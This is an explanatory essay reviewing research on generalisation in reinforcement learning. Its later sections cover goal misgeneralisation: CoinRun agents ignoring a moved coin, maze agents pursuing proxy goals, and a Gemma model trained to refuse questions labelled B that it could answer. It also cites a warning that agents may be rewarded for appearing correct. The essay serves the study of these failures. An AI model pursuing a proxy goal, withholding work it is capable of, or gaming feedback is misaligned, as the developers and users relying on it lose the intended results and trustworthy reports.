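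This criticism is fair, though isolating a factor in Procgen is inconvenient rather than impossible. Zisselman and colleagues later isolated one, but they had to alter the Maze game to hide its walls and cheese.

Seeds also provide variety that is hard to get any other way, and this variety exposes methods that work only on narrow benchmarks. *A Study of Off-Policy Learning in Environments with Procedural Content Generation* (Ehrenberg, Kirk and colleagues, 2022) found that some popular improvements to DQN on Atari did not carry over to Procgen. To keep this variety, the survey recommends a mixture in which an algorithm fills in the details of each level while the researcher controls the main factors. One existing example is Obstacle Tower, a 3D game with generated layouts and adjustable visual features. Kirk and colleagues even proposed making testing on held-out seeds the standard for all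 of reinforcement learning.

Kirk and colleagues also argued that no method is likely to improve generalisation everywhere, and that improving it in one setting could worsen it in another. They based this on an analogy with the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which any two algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. They did not prove that the theorem carries over, and the analogy is not very close, because the theorem's average includes problems with no regularities to learn, which nobody needs an agent to solve.

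The Procgen results support the weaker claim that success in one game is a poor guide to success in another, as IDAAC's scores in BigFish and Maze showed. But larger networks and more training levels helped in most of the games. The differences between remedies do not rule out a broadly better method.

The survey's doubts about the generalisation gap are easier to accept. Ranking algorithms by their gap assumes that there is one general ability to measure. Kirk and colleagues recommended comparing returns on test levels instead, preferably on several test sets that each require a different type of generalisation. There is still a case for using the gap, because benchmark games are so unlike real applications that a high score on them may mean little, and the gap at least separates generalisation from success in training.

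Finally, Kirk and colleagues gave a safety reason for studying policies that do not learn after release. If an agent keeps training, its behaviour can change, so its developers have to verify it repeatedly, whereas they need to verify a fixed policy only once. This is an advantage, although a single verification is only as good as the range of situations it covers.

The survey's main text does not discuss goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a proxy goal. In the survey's formalism, an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can have the same low test return as one that walks into a wall.

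### Which recommendations researchers took up

Kirk and colleagues called for work on generalisation in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded play without trying out actions itself. They suggested using recordings from 200 Procgen levels and testing on the full range. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Similarity Functions* (Mazoure, Kostrikov and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) presented a benchmark of this kind, with 5 million recorded steps.

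*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) made a broader comparison and described its benchmark as the first of its kind, although an earlier one existed. Two of the four researchers, Minqi Jiang and Roberta Raileanu, had commented on drafts of the survey, so the resemblance to the survey's proposal is probably not a coincidence.

They recorded PPO agents playing 200 levels of each Procgen game and trained several offline methods on the recordings. Behavioural cloning, which learns to copy the recorded actions, did better on new levels than the more elaborate methods, and PPO agents that had learned by playing did better still. But when the researchers trained and tested on a single level with recordings of mixed quality, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat behavioural cloning in most games, so the usual single-environment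 benchmarks would have favoured the wrong method for new levels.

With mixed-quality recordings from many levels, behavioural cloning scored higher than the other methods, but all the methods had similar generalisation gaps on average. Ranking them by gap would have hidden behavioural cloning's advantage, as expected from the survey's argument.

Mediratta and colleagues also tested the variety of the data separately from its quantity. Keeping the recordings at 1 million steps but spreading them over more levels, from 200 up to 100,000, greatly improved scores on new levels. When they kept 200 levels and increased the recordings from 1 million to 10 million steps, scores rose only slightly and the generalisation gap hardly changed. The CoinRun experiments had shown that more levels help agents that learn by playing, and this result extends that finding to agents that learn only from recordings.

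The same study tested reward variation with WebShop, a simulated shopping site with over a million products. Each written instruction describes an item to buy, so a new instruction changes which purchase earns reward. The agents learned from human demonstrations and then attempted 500 new instructions. Behavioural cloning again did best, though all three methods overfitted if trained for too long.

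Researchers have continued to study the offline problem. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions missing from the recordings, and some researchers suspected that too much pessimism harms generalisation. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) examines this using the survey's zero-shot definition. In its example, a simulated arm has to reach the centre of a circle. During training the arm is mounted at one of four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart, and during testing it can be mounted anywhere on the circle. Because the task is the same from every angle, the value of each action should be too.

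They proved that, for idealised networks of infinite width, even extreme pessimism need not harm generalisation if it is the same at all four points and the best action still stands out clearly enough. Milder pessimism that differs between the points can lead to much worse generalisation. In their experiments, the most effective remedy was to penalise the policy for responding differently to rotated copies of the same situation, an approach similar to DrAC's.

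The arm is also a small example of a controllable benchmark, since the researchers set the angle directly. Powderworld and Avalon, both from 2022 and listed by Mediratta and colleagues, are more ambitious environments. But the field still relied on seeds after the survey. Both offline benchmarks used Procgen, as did ExpGen in 2023.

Unlike Kirk and colleagues, Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classifies methods by what they modify: the training algorithm, the rewards, the observations, the dynamics or the policy's choice of actions. Each modification can also serve as a test. For example, researchers can alter images during training to improve generalisation, or alter the images given to a trained agent to measure it.

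Korkmaz covers more topics, including exploration, inflated value estimates and adversarial changes to the agent's observations. Korkmaz's basic measure of generalisation compares the returns of two policies in the same environment. It can show which policy handles unseen states better, but an agent that had memorised the environment would also score well. Kirk and colleagues had considered sorting methods by what they change, but decided against it because it does little to help practitioners choose a method for a given problem. Their scheme is more useful than Korkmaz's for the question of unseen levels.

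### Pretrained models and unseen games

The Procgen agents started with random weights and learned only from their training levels. Large language models are pretrained on enormous amounts of text, which may supply the prior knowledge that extrapolation seems to need. But outsiders rarely know everything in a model's training data, so they cannot specify C_train or calculate a generalisation gap. They can only try to build tests that the training data is unlikely to cover.

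The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a test of this kind. It is a set of turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player receives no instructions and has to work out the rules, and even the goal, by acting. The designers made 25 games public and kept 110 private, and they deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of the ten completed on first contact.

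The score for a level compares the number of actions an AI system takes with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, the score is (10/100)² = 1%. A level the system doesn't complete scores zero. A system that completed every level with about 19% more actions than the baseline would score roughly 70% in total, even though it solved every game.

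In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of four frontier models, and the others scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize results in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

The setup matters because people can overfit it to the games even when the model's weights stay fixed. The ARC Prize Foundation tested this with a harness (software that gives a model tools and strategies) that researchers had built around a few public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation therefore keeps specially built harnesses off its official leaderboard. For the same reason, GPT-6.2 Astra's score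 on the standard setup compares more fairly with the March scores than its 100% on the adapted setup.

GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard setup weakens the survey's use of the No Free Lunch analogy, because a single general-purpose model got that score across games with different rules and goals. The score is still consistent with the theorem itself, since the games all draw on a small stock of ideas about objects, geometry, simple physics and purposeful behaviour, which makes them a tiny and orderly subset of all possible problems.

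## How alignment researchers used these benchmarks to study wrong goals, 2019 to 2026

The researchers who built and used Procgen mostly cared about how well an agent scored on new levels. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, also wanted to know what an agent was doing when it scored badly, because it might be skilfully pursuing the wrong goal.

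In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned that an agent may learn a proxy goal even when the reward function is correct. Training favours any policy that earns high reward on the training levels, and policies with quite different goals may earn the same reward there. They focused on mesa-optimisation, in which a trained network itself searches for actions that serve some objective. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger explained the name as the opposite of meta-optimisation, because the extra optimisation happens one level below the expected one instead of one level above.

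The Alignment Newsletter summarised two proposals for testing whether agents learn the wrong goals. Hubinger wanted to train an agent in an environment with several possible proxy goals and then see which one it followed in a new environment. In his example, an agent learns to reach the end of a maze, which is always marked by a green arrow, and then plays a larger maze with the arrow in a different place. Matthew Barnett proposed a maze of keys and chests, in which opening a chest earns reward and uses up a key. Keys are scarce in training, so Barnett expected the agent to learn to seek them out and to keep collecting them when they became plentiful. He compared this to the human craving for food, which was scarce for our ancestors.

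In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues carried out versions of both proposals and added an experiment in CoinRun. They released a preprint in May 2021 and published the final version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2022. The work relied directly on Procgen, which supplied the games for all but one of the experiments. The survey by Kirk and colleagues appeared six months after the preprint, so it cannot have prompted the original experiments. The ICML version cites the survey as a review of research on generalisation and thanks Robert Kirk for feedback on a draft.

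### The moved coin

The team trained agents with PPO on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The team called this goal misgeneralisation, a term Rohin Shah had suggested. In their slides, Langosco and colleagues compared it with a capability generalisation failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's images.

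In the survey's terms, the coin's position is one factor in the context. The layout and obstacles vary across the training contexts, but the coin is always at the end of the level, so moving it is extrapolation along one factor. Procgen's usual test on unseen seeds could not have revealed the problem, and training on more seeds would not have fixed it, because every seed puts the coin at the end.

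One objection is that training did not distinguish the two goals. If the coin is always at the end, "reach the coin" and "run to the end" earn the same reward, so it seems unfair to call either a mistake. Langosco and colleagues accept that the task is underspecified, and say that the agent will then learn the intended goal only if its built-in tendencies happen to favour it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states more generally, as a lemma, that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. Hubinger had foreseen this problem and asked for proxy goals that were not identical in training.

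Training sets in which the goals sometimes differ are therefore more informative. The team trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. Random placement in 2% of levels made goal misgeneralisation much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. The team also measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level collected it more often than that, so they were not wholly indifferent to it.

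The team found that PPO's policy (the actor) and its value estimate (the critic) had learned different wrong things. They first compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from various parts of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so an actor that followed the critic's values would have stopped there or turned back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. A better critic might therefore not be enough to correct the policy's goal.

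The agent walked through the wall, which fits the goal "move right" better than the goal of reaching the coin's original location. An agent with the second goal would have had no reason to go through the wall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still follows a common retelling, using the moved coin to explain goal misgeneralisation and describing the agent as going to the coin's original location.

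### Mazes, keys and chests

The team's first maze experiment is close to Hubinger's proposal. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner of the maze. When the team moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, using a larger region for each successive agent. As the region grew, the agents scored better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. The cheese was not always in the corner in these training mazes, so the objection about identical goals does not apply to them.

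In the second maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the only route to the gem crossed the red line). It seemed to prefer colour to shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They found that shrinking the picture to the agent's 64 × 64 pixels made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time, which may have favoured the gem. They redrew both objects and simplified the maze. Most of their first 100 agents, which differed only in their random seed, still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but many of them preferred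 the line when it was green.

This seems to happen mainly because of how images encode colour. The network receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. An agent can learn to find a yellow line from either grid, and which one it uses can depend on the random seed. Against a plain black background, an agent that relies on the green grid cannot detect a red line, but it can detect a yellow gem. Agents that chose a green line over a red one also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. There were exceptions, including an agent that preferred green lines to red lines and red lines to yellow gems.

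A later study found the opposite tendency. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross and then offered them pairs of other objects. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The 89% result is therefore specific to one set of images and one training procedure, and is a poor basis for predicting what other networks will prefer.

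Brown and Young also trained most of the agents on two objects, one after the other. An agent that had learned to value a feature of the first object still valued it after training on the second, even if the second object lacked that feature. Reversing the order could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Predicting what an agent will pursue may therefore require knowing its whole training history.

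Langosco and colleagues adapted Procgen's Heist into a task with keys and chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although they needed only half of them. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen. Collecting keys was a step towards the reward but earned none in itself. The team suggest that agents learned to seek keys partly because they encountered them more often than the reward.

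### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

The team list two preconditions for goal misgeneralisation:

1. The training environment is varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in the new setting.
2. Some proxy goal goes together with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it in the new setting.

Most complex tasks meet both conditions, but neither guarantees that the agent will learn the proxy. The agent is more likely to do so if the proxy is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback.

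Their formal definition has two parts. The policy must earn low reward in the new setting, and its behaviour there must look more like that of an "agent" than that of a "device". In this definition, an agent is a policy that pursues some reward function, and a device is a policy that no process has optimised for a goal. For a path τ through the environment, the test compares two probabilities:

P_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R)

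P_device(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R and the second over possible devices d. P(R) and P(d) are the weights the researcher gives each possibility in advance. The policy counts as goal-directed if P_agent is larger on average.

The team tried this in a small gridworld, where each possible reward function rewards reaching one particular square. One policy kept going to the goal's old square after the goal had moved. Its path had a probability of about e⁻¹⁴ under the agent hypothesis and e⁻³⁰ under the device hypothesis, so the test classed it as an agent with near certainty. Another policy had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The corresponding probabilities for its path were about e⁻⁷² and e⁻⁶⁹, which implied only a 7% chance that it was an agent.

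In a gridworld, the researcher can list every possible goal. The team acknowledge that in larger environments it is hard to choose sensible weights for all possible reward functions, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable. For the Procgen games, they inferred the goals from the agents' behaviour. They also point out that an agent can pursue the wrong goal without searching internally for actions, so their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

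A deeper difficulty is that the same behaviour can fit more than one combination of goal and skill. An agent that relies on the green grid and ignores a red line might be seeking anything that shows up in green, or it might be seeking lines but be unable to see the red one. The moved coin result is similarly ambiguous. The paper's own introduction suggests that the agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new place, which sounds more like poor perception than a different goal.

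In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the concept to any learning system, including language models that learn a task from a few examples in their prompt. They also required that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and counted it as capable if a little extra tuning could make it do the task well. This gives a practical way to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of capability, although they call their definition of capability provisional.

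The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can worsen the other. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. If the scoring model is biased, improving the predictions makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome. But *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which accepts the distinction as a description of behaviour, argues that teaching an agent to judge which targets it can reach reduces both kinds of failure.

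Some evidence also suggests that it is useful to describe these agents as having preferences. Brown and Young used part of each agent's choices to give every object a single score. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. A policy made up of unrelated habits would probably be less consistent, and nothing in training required consistency between objects that the agent had never seen together.

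### Shorts, sun and ice cream

The CoinRun result suggests that more varied training data fixes goal misgeneralisation. In 2022 Robert Kirk, who led the survey, and David Krueger, who co-wrote the goal misgeneralisation paper, argued that more data does not necessarily solve distributional shift for large models that learn to predict a fixed body of data and then have to act in the world.

In their example, a model predicts whether people will buy ice cream from whether they are wearing shorts. It cannot observe the weather. People in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% of the time when it is not. If s is the share of shorts-wearers who are out in the sun, the best prediction is

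P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9 · s + 0.25 · (1 − s)

If s is 0.8 in the training data, the model learns to predict 0.77. In a cloudier place where s is 0.2, the right figure is 0.38. Adding data from the cloudier place moves the model's prediction somewhere between the two figures, which is wrong for both places. The model needs an input that identifies the place each example comes from, or its training data must have the same mix of weather as the place where people will use it.

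Kirk and Krueger called this kind of mistake causal confusion. It matters more when the model has to act, since a model that treats shorts as a cause of ice cream sales might hand out shorts to sell ice cream. They argued that causal confusion about something connected to the model's goal could lead to goal misgeneralisation.

One reply was that scale would solve the problem. It held that training a large model amounts to compressing its data, and that the true causes compress the data better than a shallow pattern such as the link between shorts and ice cream. As models grow, they should therefore discard the shallow patterns. Another reply was that a deep network could infer the weather from other clues, such as sunscreen. Kirk and Krueger's side answered that a model trained only on fixed data can guess at hidden causes but needs labels or experiments to check which guesses are right.

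The replies are persuasive when the data contains enough clues. If the data contains no information about the weather, even a bigger model can't infer it. CoinRun is an easier case than the ice cream example, because the coin is visible and "go to the coin" is the best rule in every level. Training on a few levels with a moved coin can therefore teach an agent the right goal without making it play worse in the others.

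### Minimax regret as a remedy

If a few revealing levels can correct an agent's goal, a training method could look for such levels and train on them more often. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied this idea mathematically and then in gridworlds.

They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still lose more than an amount C of the true return. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets in deployment are distinguishing. In the rest, pursuing the proxy loses no true return. Returns range from 0 to 1, and training finds some policy whose result is within ε of the best possible.

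The first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximises average return. If α is no larger than ε, training could produce at least one policy that, in use, pursues the proxy perfectly and falls short of the best true return by more than βC. For example, if 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, ignoring the true goal in them lowers average return by at most 0.01, so training that is accurate only to within 0.02 may produce such a policy. The theorem does not establish how likely this is.

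The second theorem is about training that minimises the agent's regret on its worst level:

minimise over policies π: max over levels θ of regret(π, θ)

A rare level now counts as much as a common one. The theorem assumes that the policy can identify which level it is in, so some policy plays every level optimally and has zero regret. Any policy within ε of that one has a regret of at most ε on every level, so its performance on the true goal is at most ε below the best possible on any mixture of levels it meets later.

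This guarantee covers only the levels that the training method can choose from. It also requires the reward to be correct in the distinguishing levels, which might be exactly the unusual cases that a designer overlooked.

For the experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%.

- **Cheese in the corner:** the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and a distinguishing level puts it elsewhere.
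- **Cheese on a dish:** the cheese and a dish are usually in the same place, and a distinguishing level separates them.
- **Keys and chests:** there are usually 3 keys and 10 chests, and a distinguishing level has 10 keys and 3 chests.

When levels were drawn at random, agents in the first and third games learned the proxy goal unless at least about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. These results are also the best answer to the objection that the training levels never distinguished the two goals, because some of these levels did and the agents still learned the wrong goal.

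The regret-based methods, modified PLR and ACCEL, generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. Modified PLR replays levels on which the agent has high regret, and ACCEL also makes small edits to levels. With the cheese in the corner, agents trained with both methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When the researchers calculated regret exactly, by solving each maze with an algorithm, ACCEL was highly robust in all three games at every share above zero.

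When ACCEL had to estimate the best possible return from the highest return achieved so far, it did worse than random selection in keys and chests. Agents rarely achieved a high return by chance in the distinguishing levels, so the estimates were biased and ACCEL chose the wrong levels. When there were no distinguishing levels in training, ACCEL could succeed only if its edits could create some.

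### Language models

Researchers have started to study wrong goals in language models, though there is less evidence than for game-playing agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, warns that training on feedback may reward an agent for appearing correct instead of completing its task, and that a small error in the learned goal can affect many later actions. One proposed safeguard is to score each step of a model's reasoning. According to the review, the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that it would catch an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task.

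Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, cite Langosco and colleagues and similarly distinguish failures of capability from capable behaviour that developers did not intend. They built a language model designed to generalise badly. They first taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. The questions are the same under both labels.

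The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled A. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the training never penalised correct answers to the latter. The questions were identical apart from their labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. However, refusing is hardly a proxy goal like running to the end of a level, and a failure that researchers built in cannot show how often such failures arise naturally.

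In another version, each question was labelled with a year. Training on questions marked 2025 improved the model's answers for that year, but it still underperformed on 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 fixed its performance for that year but not for 2027, so a developer who retrained the model after each failure would have seen it fail again the next year.
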